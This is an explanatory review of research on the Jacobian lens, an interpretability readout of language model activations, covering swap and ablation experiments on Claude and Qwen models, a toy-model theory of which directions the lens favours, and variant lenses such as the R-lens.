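Gurnee and colleagues tested swaps more systematically on 50 factual prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept, like the spider. They replaced each intermediate with a random one from the same category and counted a swap as successful only if the model's top output became the answer implied by the replacement. Swaps along J-lens vectors succeeded in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If each prompt was tried once, the margin of error on each figure would be about 13 percentage points, so Haiku's lower rate could be due to chance.

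A swap could succeed without the model doing any two-step reasoning. If the lens vector for "ant" contains some of the vector for "6", swapping in "ant" would insert the answer directly. The researchers therefore compared swaps of intermediates with direct swaps of answers, starting at different layers. Swapping the intermediate took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network. If it had only inserted the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

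Nanda considered a related possibility, that the model represents Paris as a general Frenchness plus a direction meaning "capital city", and could combine the two without first identifying France. He thinks the difference in depth makes this unlikely, because if it were true, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well at the same layers. But when he and his colleagues repeated the test on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps did work about equally well on some of the prompts he looked at, so the evidence for a separate intermediate step is weaker in that model.

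Arithmetic provides a cleaner test. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results are 21 and 42. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced 42 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5, the probability of 70 (63 + 7) rose sharply. When they replaced 21 with 63, the probability of 133 (63 × 2 + 7) rose instead. If the vector for 63 had merely carried an answer with it, it would have pushed the model towards the same answer both times.

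The researchers also located these steps in Opus 4.5 without using lens vectors. They averaged activations over many prompts in which an intermediate had one value, did the same for another value, and added the difference at a single layer. Changing the 21 affected the answer only around layer 71, changing the 42 around layer 79, and changing the final result only in the last few layers. These depths match where each number first became prominent in the J-lens.

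### Comparing the three lenses

Like the J-lens, the logit lens and tuned lens assign a direction to each word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the three by ablating and swapping these vectors. On multihop prompts, ablating the J-lens vector for the intermediate step changed the model's output about twice as much (measured by KL divergence) as ablating the corresponding logit lens or tuned lens vector. Swaps at normal strength also succeeded substantially more often with J-lens vectors at all three model sizes.

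In early layers, the tuned lens's vectors are nearly the same as the logit lens's, so any test there that compares the J-lens with both is almost a comparison with a single alternative.

The paper's main text on the comparison describes the ablation as applying only at the readout position, but a figure caption describes it as applying at all positions, with an exception for poetry. The difference matters because only an edit at a single position tests whether the model uses the particular activation that the readout describes.

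### How much of the effect is built in

J-lens vectors are defined by their effects on the output, so they should have large effects on it. The ablation result still isn't circular, because the correct answer is "8" and the definition doesn't specify how "spider" affects "8" in this prompt. But KL divergence measures any change in the output, and J-lens vectors also tend to lie in directions that later layers amplify regardless of the prompt.

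For example, suppose that the later layers multiply an activation's first coordinate by 4 and leave its second unchanged, and that a word's unembedding row is $(1, 1)$. The logit lens's vector for the word is $(1, 1)$, and the J-lens's is $(4, 1)$. Adding a vector of length 1 to the activation moves the final activation by about 2.9 if the vector points in the logit lens's direction, and by about 3.9, or about a third farther, if it points in the J-lens's. This difference exists even if the prompt has nothing to do with the word.

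Differences in the size of the edits could have the same result. Ablation removes the activation's component along a vector, and the lenses' vectors point in different directions, so the amounts removed differ. For small edits, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the edit's size, so removing a component 1.4 times as large would roughly double it. Gurnee and colleagues don't report matching the sizes in this comparison, although they matched them in several other experiments. They also set components to zero instead of to their average, so a vector along which all activations have a large constant component could seem important for the reason Belrose and colleagues gave.

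An activation may have a larger component along the J-lens's vector because that vector is closer to the model's own direction for the concept. Matching the sizes of the removed components would then remove a real advantage. A better comparison would report the size of the removed component and the effect per unit of size separately. It would also ablate J-lens vectors for words unrelated to the prompt, to show how much of the effect comes from general sensitivity.

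The swaps are better evidence, because a general disturbance would rarely make "6" the most likely answer. But the sizes of the swaps also differ between lenses, so strength could still confound the comparison. Doubling the strength made more of the J-lens's swaps succeed, and it might do the same for the other lenses. A fairer test would try each lens at several strengths and compare the best success rates.

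Gurnee and colleagues also tested a fitted readout that did much better than the tuned lens. To build their template lens, they had Claude write short passages that each lead up to a given word, and averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages. They subtracted the average for the other words and multiplied by the inverse covariance of the activations:

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

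where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The calculation requires no derivatives. Nevertheless, swaps along template vectors succeeded about as often as swaps along J-lens vectors. They did slightly worse on the 50 two-hop prompts and slightly better on the single-token concepts in another set. The template lens could also handle names of several tokens. Replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed a composer's nationality from Russian to German, which the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the names could not do.

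A readout fitted to correlations can therefore still find directions that the model uses. Stein's lemma partly explains this, because the template formula would equal an average derivative if activations were Gaussian and the output depended on only one of them. The template lens sometimes showed the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does, but its vectors still worked well in swaps, so the tuned lens's poor results in swaps need a separate explanation. One possibility is that its matrix stays close to the identity matrix it starts from.

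### Representations built without the J-lens

Another way to address the circularity is to start from a representation built without the J-lens. For each intermediate concept in 90 two-hop prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe by averaging the activations from other prompts that imply the same concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. They then split each probe into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, which accounted for roughly 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance, and a remainder.

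| Edit | Share of trials in which the answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| Swap along the J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| Swap along the J-lens part of the probes | 61% |
| Swap along the remainder | 28% |
| Swap along the remainder, with the J-lens coordinates clamped | 6% |

Size is unlikely to explain this result. If the J-lens part has 10 to 15 percent of the variance, the remainder is 2.4 to 3 times as long, so swapping the remainder probably moves the activation further. Yet it changed the answer less than half as often. The experiment shows that the effective part of the representation lies mostly in the directions the J-lens reads. This is partly expected, because the researchers divided the probe using the J-lens vectors, which point towards directions with a large average effect.

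In the last row, the researchers held the J-lens coordinates for the concept at their values from an unedited run. They conclude that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept along J-lens vectors. Holding the coordinates fixed blocks this route, but it also keeps the original concept in place. If the coordinates for "spider" stay at full strength in every layer, they may keep the answer at "8" even if the remainder has a separate effect. The drop to 6 percent supports only the weaker conclusion that the remainder can rarely override those coordinates.

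In a similar experiment that did match the sizes of the edits, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swaps along J-lens vectors put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 88 percent of trials. Swaps along the J-lens part of an independently built concept vector did so in 59 percent, and swaps along the remainder in 5 percent. The difference is even larger than in the two-hop test, but the task is also closer to the J-lens's definition, since the model only has to say the word the vector stands for.

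General sensitivity also can't easily explain which abilities survive a much broader ablation. The researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position across a band of layers, except vectors for words the model was likely to say next. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, while multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. If the vectors merely lay in directions that every computation is sensitive to, all of these tasks should have suffered. However, the tasks that survived mostly involve choosing an option or copying text, and they may tolerate any disturbance better than tasks such as translation or writing a sonnet, which did suffer.

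### Words that appear but have no effect

Even if J-lens vectors generally have causal effects, a particular word in the readout may not affect the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, including the Spanish one mentioned earlier, each in a language that was clear but never named. For each passage, they set four kinds of task and swapped the lens vector of the true language for that of another. These are the full results for the Spanish passage, with the Spanish vector swapped for the French one:

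| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Infer something from it, such as a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens at similar rates in all four tasks. Over the eight passages, the swap changed the answer in essentially every trial of the first two tasks and had little effect on the other two, a difference no one could have seen from the readouts alone.

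The swap covered only the tokens of the question, so when the model continues the passage, it can still attend to the Spanish words themselves and to the unedited activations at their positions. The unchanged answers show that continuing the text doesn't depend on the "Spanish" component at the question tokens, but the model may still use that component elsewhere in the passage.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that information is conscious when it is available to many processes in the brain at once. In an invited commentary on these results, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues write that the difference between the tasks agrees with this theory, because the swaps affected deliberate inferences but not routine processing. The practical point about readouts does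 not depend on whether the comparison with the brain is apt.

The use of a concept can also depend on the layer, so a concept that appears in a readout may be helping the model either say the word or avoid it. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, which implied France without naming it, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Across 63 such items, ablating the implied concept's J-lens vector between layers 38 and 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept, but made the model about five times as likely to say it when the task was to avoid it. An edit of equal size along another concept's vector had a much smaller effect. Between layers 75 and 92, ablating the implied concept's vector made the model less likely to say the concept under either instruction.

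### Information that the model uses but the readout misses

The opposite error occurs when a model uses information that the J-lens doesn't show. To continue text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters are in the current line. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven such passages and compared three tasks. When the model continued one passage, it broke its lines at about the right column, but no number appeared among the top J-lens tokens anywhere in the prompt. When asked for the width of a line, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions.

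They then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, at every position. The reported width changed from "46" to "65", and the first letter from "F" to "S", but the line still broke at the same place. The same pattern held across the eleven passages.

The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it seems, because a swap changes an activation in proportion to the difference between the two coordinates, and swapping numbers that are barely present does almost nothing. The model also broke its lines correctly while the readout showed no numbers, which is more telling. The model must have had some estimate of the width in a form that the lens vectors for number words don't capture.

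In the arithmetic example, swapping the lens vectors for either 4 or 17 likewise had essentially no effect on the model's answer to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, even though the result depends on both numbers. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model performs the first addition outside the directions that the J-lens covers. Dehaene and colleagues point to earlier findings that a model's own account of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it added them. A lens designed to find what a model can put into words could also miss how the model does the addition.

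A swap can therefore fail even when the model uses the concept and keeps only one copy of it, because the direction that represents the concept may differ from the word's lens vector.

### Imprecise edits and an open-model replication

Nanda expects errors in the lens vectors to matter more for interventions than for reading. If a vector only approximates the model's direction for a concept, ablating it removes only part of the concept. A stronger edit can compensate, but it also adds more of the vector's error to the activation. Doubling the strength of the swaps made more of them succeed, which is consistent with this account.

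The vectors for several related words may also together represent one concept. Dehaene and colleagues note that the roughly 25 J-lens vectors active at one time often overlap in meaning and may describe aspects of a single thing. In one of the original experiments, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese. To change its answer from "big" to "long", Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vectors for both "big" and "bigger" for those of "long" and "longer". Removing only one of several such vectors could leave most of a concept in place, which would make the model seem to rely on the concept less than it does.

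Dehaene and colleagues also asked whether concepts become active gradually or all at once, as their theory predicts for the brain. This matters because derivatives can miss effects that appear only above a threshold. In an analysis added after their first draft, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly as they varied the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The switch became no sharper in later layers, so most of the threshold effect seems to arise before the layers where the J-lens works best. The effect would therefore mainly affect lenses fitted to earlier layers, where the readouts are already noisy.

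The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B also included interventions on concepts the original experiments had not examined. Nanda and his colleagues found four Chinese tokens, meaning roughly "this sentence" or "what does it mean", that appeared in the J-lens when the genre or context of a sentence was unclear, such as after a line that could be either prose or the start of a poem. Pushing activations away from these tokens' lens vectors made the model worse at working out the context. Nanda calls the result preliminary, because it is hard to rule out that the push simply impaired the model, and the tokens might indicate confusion without helping to resolve it.

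## Toy models whose hidden variables are known

Claude broke its lines at the right column while the J-lens showed no numbers, so the readout missed something the model must have used. Researchers noticed this only because they knew what the task required. Nobody has a complete list of the variables a large language model uses on ordinary text, so nobody can count how many a readout misses.

In a toy model, researchers write the random process that generates the training text, so they know every variable that helps predict the next token and can calculate how well the best possible predictor would do. A small model that predicts as well as this best predictor must be using all of these variables.

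*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, by Mitchell Ostrow and three colleagues at MIT and Cornell, applies the J-lens to toy models whose hidden variables are known. It also derives which directions the lens favours, without assuming that activations are Gaussian.

### Three factors

The theory concerns the lens's matrix $J$, before the unembedding turns its output into words. For a unit vector $v$, the length of $Jv$ measures how strongly the lens responds to that direction. If this length is near zero, the activation's component along $v$ hardly affects the readout.

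Let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the Jacobian in one context $c$, from an activation to the final activation $\tau$ positions later. Averaging over $\tau$ gives a matrix $G_c$ for each context, and averaging those over contexts gives $J$. The weight is then a product of three factors:

$$\|Jv\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v),$$

$$a = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|,\qquad \rho_\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v\|}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|},\qquad \rho_c = \frac{\|Jv\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v\|}.$$

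- Magnitude, $a$, is the average size of the effect of a push along $v$, whichever way the effect points.
- Lag coherence, $\rho_\tau$, is the share of that size that remains after averaging over later positions. It is 1 if the effect points the same way at every later position, and lower if the effect turns or changes sign.
- Context coherence, $\rho_c$, is the share that remains after averaging over contexts as well.

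Suppose a push changes a single output by 4 and then 2 at the next two positions in one context, and by 1 and then −3 in another. The average size of these changes is 2.5. The averages within the two contexts are 3 and −1, with an average size of 2, so the lag coherence is $2/2.5 = 0.8$. The overall average is 1, so the context coherence is $1/2 = 0.5$. Multiplying the average size by the two coherences gives the overall average, $2.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1$.

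The formula holds for any collection of matrices because the denominators cancel, so it becomes a testable theory only when something other than the Jacobians predicts the three factors.

The first singular direction of $J$ is the direction with the greatest weight, and its weight is the first singular value. The second singular direction has the greatest weight among those at right angles to the first, and so on. A word's lens vector is a mixture of these directions. Each direction's share depends on its singular value and on how well its effect on the final activation matches the word's unembedding row. Directions with high weights therefore tend to dominate the lens vectors of all words.

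### Three variables on rings

The task builds on earlier work with hidden Markov models, random processes in which unseen variables change from step to step and produce the visible tokens. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that the activations of a transformer trained on such a process linearly encode the probabilities an optimal predictor would assign to the hidden states. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained transformers on five independent hidden processes at once. The activations came to occupy about 10 dimensions, enough to track each process separately, whereas tracking every joint combination would have required 242.

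Ostrow and colleagues use three independent variables, each at one of eight places on a ring. At each step, a variable does one of two things:

1. With a probability called its persistence, it moves forward by a fixed number of places (its speed), with a random error of up to one place.
2. Otherwise it jumps to a random place.

One token in five reveals the places of all three variables, and the rest are blank. The vocabulary therefore has $8^3 + 1 = 513$ tokens. Because most tokens are blank, a good predictor has to store the last revealed places and compute where the variables have moved since.

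The optimal predictor, a Bayes filter, can represent its main belief about each variable as an arrow. The arrow points to the expected position on the ring, and its length measures confidence. A reveal resets the arrow. At each step, the filter turns the arrow by the angle $\theta$ that matches the variable's speed and multiplies its length by a factor $s$, which is 0.77 for a persistence of 0.9.

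The J-lens of this filter has an exact formula. A change in what a token reveals affects later beliefs until the next reveal, which wipes it out. The chance that no reveal comes for $\tau$ steps is $0.8^\tau$, and adding up the effects over all later positions gives the weight

$$\sigma = \frac{s\,r}{|1 - r e^{i\theta}|}, \qquad r = 0.8\,s.$$

When the variable is constant, $\theta$ is zero and the denominator is smallest. If the variable changes, the effects at successive positions point in different directions and partly cancel.

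To vary context coherence, the researchers used variables with only two places and added a key. The key was visible in every token and determined whether the next reveal showed a variable's true place or the opposite one. It never reversed the reveals for one variable, reversed them one time in eight for another, and reversed them half the time for the third.

The table gives the predictions for the filter. The weights in the second and third rows follow from the published formulas and settings.

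| What varies | Settings | Factor it changes | Predicted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 | Magnitude: 1.50, 1.23, 0.82 | 1.50, 1.23, 0.82 |
| Places moved per step | 0, 2, 4 | Lag coherence: 1, 0.35, 0.24 | 1.23, 0.40, 0.29 |
| Share of displays reversed | 0, 1/8, 1/2 | Context coherence: 1, 0.75, 0 | 3.01, 2.26, 0 |

### How well the predictions held

The measured values for the filter matched the theory in all three experiments. As a harder test, the researchers trained eight transformers for each experiment, each with two layers and a residual stream of 128 entries. They trained these models only to predict the next token, and all of them learned to do so about as well as the filter.

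For the transformers, the theory predicts only the order of the variables, because the networks produce scores for tokens while the filter produces probabilities. When persistence varied, the J-lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in all eight models. When speed varied, it did so in every model at layer 0 (the token embeddings) and in all but one at layer 1. The order was also as predicted in the experiment with keys, but the results were noisier, and several of the lens's directions matched the key, or whether the token was blank, instead of one of the three variables.

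A random ordering of three variables would be correct one time in six, so chance can't explain this agreement. The sizes of the factors agreed less well. In the transformers, the variable whose display was reversed half the time had a context coherence well above zero, and the other two had lower values than predicted.

A further experiment tested a more precise prediction, the point at which two variables swap ranks. One variable stood still, and its persistence differed from model to model. The other moved and had a persistence of 0.95. If the moving variable went a quarter of the way round at each step, the formula predicts the swap when the still variable has a persistence of 0.65. At that point, the J-lens gives the two variables the same weight, even though the moving one is much more predictable. Three steps after a reveal, the moving variable's arrow still has 53 percent of its full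 length, compared with 17 percent for the still variable's.

The filter's swaps occurred where the formula predicted. Across 220 transformers, the formula's average error was at most about 0.07, with opposite signs at the two layers. The predicted point ranges only from 0.77 to 0.58 over the four speeds, so the theory is useful for the transformers but far from exact.

### A variable that the model needs but the lens ranks last

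The third experiment is a concrete example of the cancellation described in earlier sections. A token might show "up" for the variable whose display is reversed half the time.

If the previous key was +1, the variable is up, and strengthening the evidence for "up" by one unit raises the filter's belief in "up" by 0.90 at the next position if no new reveal comes. If the key was −1, the variable is actually down, and the same change lowers the belief by 0.90. The two cases are equally common, so the average derivative is zero at every later position.

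The magnitude ignores signs, so it is 3.01 for all three variables. The lag coherence is 1. The filter tracks the reversed variable as accurately as the other two because the key is always visible. It depends just as much on the displayed value, but the J-lens gives that value no weight.

This result applies to the displayed value before the filter combines it with the key. Once the filter has inferred that the variable is down, that belief affects later beliefs the same way in every context, so a lens applied to the belief would give the variable its full weight. In a language model, the J-lens might likewise miss a reversed word at first and show the corrected meaning a few layers later.

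Ostrow and colleagues suggest that the transformers' higher context coherence reflects a general bias towards representations that work the same way in all contexts. A simpler explanation for the result at layer 1 is that the first layer may already have applied the key. That can't explain the result at layer 0, where the activation contains only the current token.

Squaring the effects before averaging would prevent the cancellation. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, do this for an image model by averaging $J^{\top}J$, which measures how strongly the output responds to each direction. Effects of +0.90 and −0.90 average to zero, but their squares average to 0.81. However, squaring discards how the output changes, so this method could show that a language model is sensitive to a direction without identifying a word for that direction.

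### Weight and variance

A direction's weight in the lens also doesn't measure how much activations vary along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with two directions. A push along the first always has the same effect, while the effect of a push along the second changes sign across positions and contexts and averages to zero, so the lens selects only the first.

If the activations have variance $\beta$ along the first direction and 1 along the second, the selected direction accounts for $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of the total variance. That is about 1 percent when $\beta$ is 0.01 and 99 percent when $\beta$ is 99. The Jacobians are the same in both cases, so the lens is too.

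This result is consistent with any share of variance, so it doesn't predict the small share that J-lens components account for in Claude. It does show that a small share is no evidence against a direction's importance. Variance matters more for a trained readout. An exact least-squares fit would give the same matrix as the J-lens in this example, but gradient descent would learn the first direction slowly if activations hardly varied along it.

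### Lenses tuned to a frequency

The J-lens gives low weight to moving variables because it adds up effects that point in different directions. Ostrow and colleagues propose turning the effects back into line before adding them:

$$J^{\omega} = \mathbb{E}_c\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{\tau=1}^{H} e^{-i\omega\tau}K_{c,\tau}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of later positions, and $\omega$ is the angle per position by which the lens turns the effects back. These are called $\omega$-J-lenses. With $\omega = 0$, the result is the ordinary average. With $\omega = \pi$, every second term changes sign, so an effect that alternates in sign adds up instead of cancelling. In the filter, this raises the weight from 0.29 to 1.23 for the variable that moves four places per step, and lowers it from 1.23 to 0.29 for the still variable.

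In the trained transformers, each variable's weight also peaked when $\omega$ was close to that variable's rotation rate. The published comparison shows one training run, with the theoretical curves rescaled to fit. The researchers suggest that high frequencies could pick out information that changes from word to word, such as syntax, but they did not test this on a language model. For most values of $\omega$, the matrix contains complex numbers, so a readout in words would need a rule for ranking complex scores.

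### What a trained readout should show

The study fits regressions to the known variables to check which variable each direction of the lens corresponds to. It doesn't fit a tuned lens or any other readout trained on the model's output, but the task is simple enough to work out part of what such a readout should show.

A tuned lens at layer 0 should treat the three variables in the speed experiment equally, because they are equally predictable one step after a reveal and an affine map can correct for a fixed turn. The J-lens instead gives them weights of 1.23, 0.40 and 0.29. For the variable with the half-reversed display, the tuned lens should do no better than the J-lens at this layer, because the displayed value cannot be predicted better than chance without the earlier key.

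To compare the methods on the J-lens's own target, we can fit a linear map from a revealed place to the filter's belief $\tau$ positions later. The fitted slope has size $s^{\tau+1}$, while the average derivative has size $0.8^{\tau}s^{\tau+1}$. At $\tau = 5$, the slope is about three times the derivative.

The extra factor comes from later reveals. When a new token reveals the variable again, the filter discards the old evidence, so changing that evidence has no further effect. But the new place is correlated with the old one, and the regression attributes this correlation to the old evidence. The theory of fitted maps predicts this error from other positions, and here it occurs in a case where every variable is known.

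The fitted weights in the speed experiment, summed over later positions, are 2.55, 0.47 and 0.33. They overstate the effect of the still variable by a factor of two but leave the order unchanged. In the experiment on swapped ranks, with the quarter-turn variable, the two methods would give different orders only if the still variable's persistence were between 0.59 and 0.65. That range is narrower than the transformers' largest deviation from the theory, so comparing ranks would be a poor way to tell the methods apart.

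Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the closest experimental evidence in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open language models long sequences of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, and fitted tuned lenses to the language models' own outputs. In early to middle layers, the lenses' predictions were closer to the true probabilities than the language models' final outputs were.

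Balcells and colleagues suggest that the models compute a nearly optimal prediction early, and that patterns learned in pretraining then make it less accurate. But when a simple map like the lens is fitted to an output with irregular errors, it tends to average those errors out. The lens could therefore be more accurate than the output even if no layer ever used the better prediction.

Although they did not fit a J-lens, their processes would suit a direct comparison between it and a tuned lens. In three of the four families, part of the belief about the hidden state affects the probabilities of later tokens but not those of the next token. Nothing in a tuned lens's training would make it show that part, but a J-lens could.

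### From rings to language

The toy task differs from language in ways that favour the theory. Its three variables are independent, and the tokens show them directly. In language, thousands of overlapping concepts share the same directions, and most of them matter at only a few positions. The study also compares directions but doesn't check whether the top-ranked tokens name the right state, which someone reading a lens would want to know.

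Ostrow and colleagues use lag coherence to explain a result from Claude. When the model had to concentrate on one subject while working on another task, the J-lens showed the subject. They attribute this to the subject being present at all positions. But lag coherence measures whether a push at one position has a steady effect later. A concept can be present at all positions without lag coherence, so the explanation needs a further assumption.

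The three factors also describe only the lens's matrix, which is the same for every prompt. Whether a variable appears in a readout depends on the activation too. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, tested this on open language models by asking different questions about the same text, with a known hidden variable such as the text's language.

In Qwen3.6-27B, a linear probe identified the language in 58 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the question, compared with about 5 percent by chance. It did so even when the question had nothing to do with the language. The J-lens ranked the language higher when the question required it, and Mazaheri traced the difference mainly to attention in the middle layers moving that information to the final position. Three model components shifted the J-lens readout by amounts within 12 percent of one another, but their effects on the answer differed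 by a factor of 7.4. The strength of the readout is therefore a poor measure of how much the model relies on a variable, even when the lens shows the right one.

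## Variants that alter one ingredient of a readout

The J-lens and the tuned lens differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference makes the J-lens better at finding intermediate concepts. Researchers have since built variants that change one part of a lens's method and keep most of the rest. Some of these work about as well as the J-lens without computing a true derivative.

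### Small changes to the J-lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared five readout recipes on Sonnet 4.5, each with two ways of averaging. They scored each version on how well it recovered intermediates and how much ablating its vectors changed the output. The scores were fairly similar.

The default lens of Gurnee and colleagues measures effects on the penultimate layer, which recovered slightly more intermediates than measuring effects on the final layer. They suggest that the last layer specialises in adjusting next-token probabilities and holds less information about meaning.

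One variant freezes the attention weights. Changing the activation at "Sun" can affect the activation at "is" in two ways, by changing the content that "is" copies from "Sun" and by changing how strongly "is" attends to "Sun". Ordinary backpropagation includes both effects, while the frozen version includes only the change in content. Ablating the lens vectors sometimes had a larger effect when they were computed with frozen attention, even though the matrix then omits part of the derivative.

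Taking the median of each matrix entry across prompts, instead of the mean, removes rare effects. If a push has an effect of size 1 in 10% of prompts and no effect in the rest, the mean is 0.1 and the median is 0. The mean recovered intermediates slightly better, which suggests that some of these rare effects carry useful information.

Adding prompts beyond the first 10 or so matters little, but excluding early positions from each prompt made a large difference in a small model. In Sonnet 4.5, excluding the first few brought no meaningful improvement. In *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the LessWrong post discussed earlier, excluding more positions improved the J-lens's typical rank for the next token in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937 and then to 408. The logit lens still did better at all 11 layers.

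### Which pairs of positions matter

The J-lens combines Jacobians from thousands of pairs of positions. To find out which pairs contribute most, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* defines the energy of a pair as the squared size of its Jacobian:

$$E_\ell(t,t') = \left\|\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right\|^2.$$

In Qwen3-8B, a small share of the pairs carried most of the energy, and this concentration increased with depth. There were two main types of high-energy pairs. In the first, the source and target were the same position, especially in late layers. The second involved a few positions that affected many later ones or received effects from many earlier ones. The paper interprets the first type as predictions of the next few tokens and the second as the source of the concepts that the lens shows.

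Energy overstates how much a few pairs dominate the lens, because it squares each effect, whereas the lens averages the unsquared effects. If 20 Jacobians have size 3 and 80 have size 1, the large ones have 69 percent of the energy but only 43 percent of the total size. Energy also doesn't depend on the direction of an effect, so a pair can have high energy in every prompt and still contribute nothing to the average if its effects cancel.

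The paper tests its interpretation by building lenses from selected pairs, and it fits every lens on the same 200 examples. It scores them with the two counts it used to test the standard J-lens, one for intermediates and one for next tokens.

| Pairs kept | Appearances of the intermediate | Layers showing the next token |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Top 50% by energy | 18.60 | 0.98 |
| Top 20% | 22.14 | 1.00 |
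| Top 10% | 22.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 1% | 16.45 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.07 | 1.00 |
| Later positions only | 15.02 | 0.63 |

Keeping the top 20 percent raised the average number of appearances by 18 percent. The number rose by about a third on order of operations, association and typos, but fell slightly on multihop, from 16.58 to 16.35. Keeping only the top 1 percent removed too much.

These results suggest that low-energy pairs mostly add noise, but the evidence is limited. The count can rise when the lens shows the same concept in more places without finding new ones. The paper also covers only one model, reports no error bars and is labelled as work in progress. Gurnee and colleagues suspected the opposite source of noise and considered excluding prompts with unusually large Jacobians, which this filter would tend to keep. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes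 another re-estimated version, the J++-lens, motivated by noisy positions.

### What the longer horizon contributes

If the J-lens outperformed the tuned lens only because of its longer horizon, a J-lens restricted to the activation's own position should do no better than the tuned lens.

According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the single-position variants of the J-lens that Gurnee and colleagues tested appear to mildly outperform the logit lens, which outperforms the tuned lens. The J-lens's longer horizon therefore can't explain the whole gap between it and the tuned lens.

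It is less clear how much of the J-lens's lead over the logit lens comes from later tokens. Nanda attributes most of it to them, whereas Gurnee and colleagues describe their variants as performing similarly. These descriptions are hard to reconcile on the four prompt sets where the J-lens led by a wide margin, because a variant can't score close to both lenses there. Nanda also says the scores may understate how well the single-position version works, and Gurnee and colleagues found that version better than the logit lens in the late middle layers.

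The results for Qwen3-8B fit the description by Gurnee and colleagues better. The same-position lens kept 91 percent of the appearances. On association, where later targets should help most, it matched the full lens, with 4.72 appearances compared with 4.70. However, Gurnee and colleagues read the lens at one chosen position, often at punctuation, while the Qwen counts cover every position in the prompt. If "dog" appeared at "tail" but not at the end of the line, it would count only in the Qwen test.

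Later targets helped more on multihop questions. The same-position lens had 13.28 appearances, the later-position lens 16.75, and the full lens 16.58. Nanda's account of how models recall facts could explain this. At the name "Michael Jordan", a model looks up facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before the text has shown which one is relevant. These facts hardly affect the next token, but later positions can retrieve them. On order of operations, by contrast, the later-position lens had less than half as many appearances as the full lens.

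The later-position lens also shows that the J-lens is more than a corrected logit lens. The residual stream passes each activation on unchanged, so the Jacobian from a position to itself always includes the identity matrix, which on its own gives the logit lens. A Jacobian to a later position lacks this identity term, because information can reach that position only through attention. The later-position lens still had 80 percent as many appearances as the full lens.

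Even with the same horizon, a single-position J-lens differs from the tuned lens in more than its use of derivatives, because the tuned lens also has a bias term, a loss and a short training run.

### Changing the backward pass

In August 2026, Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and Neel Nanda introduced the R-lens. They suspected that the J-lens is noisy in early layers because errors accumulate as derivatives pass back through many layers. The R-lens uses the J-lens's method but replaces some of the derivatives with other numbers.

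The R-lens takes its rules from *RelP* (2025), which adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among the components that produced it. Such rules are meant partly to keep the total credit constant across layers. Ordinary derivatives don't keep it constant, so the R-lens changes them in three places.

1. *Normalisation.* Doubling a vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, so the derivative along the vector's own direction is zero. The R-lens treats the divisor as a constant, which gives that direction full credit for the output.
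2. *Activation functions.* Many models use the function $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. At $z = 2$ the output is 1.76 and the true slope is 1.09, so multiplying slope by input gives 2.18. The R-lens holds $\sigma(z)$ fixed, which gives a slope of 0.88 and a product of 1.76, equal to the output.
3. *Products.* In the earlier example of $y = x_1x_2$, multiplying the Jacobian by the input gave 12, twice the output. The R-lens halves both slopes, so the result is 6.

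With these rules, the matrix no longer measures the effect of a small change in the activation. At $z = -2$, for example, the true slope of the activation function is $-0.09$, while the R-lens uses $+0.12$, so the slope it uses can have the wrong sign. The R-lens is closer to the method in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, which freezes parts of the network so that a linear map reproduces its output. But the R-lens still differentiates attention in the ordinary way, so its map mixes both approaches.

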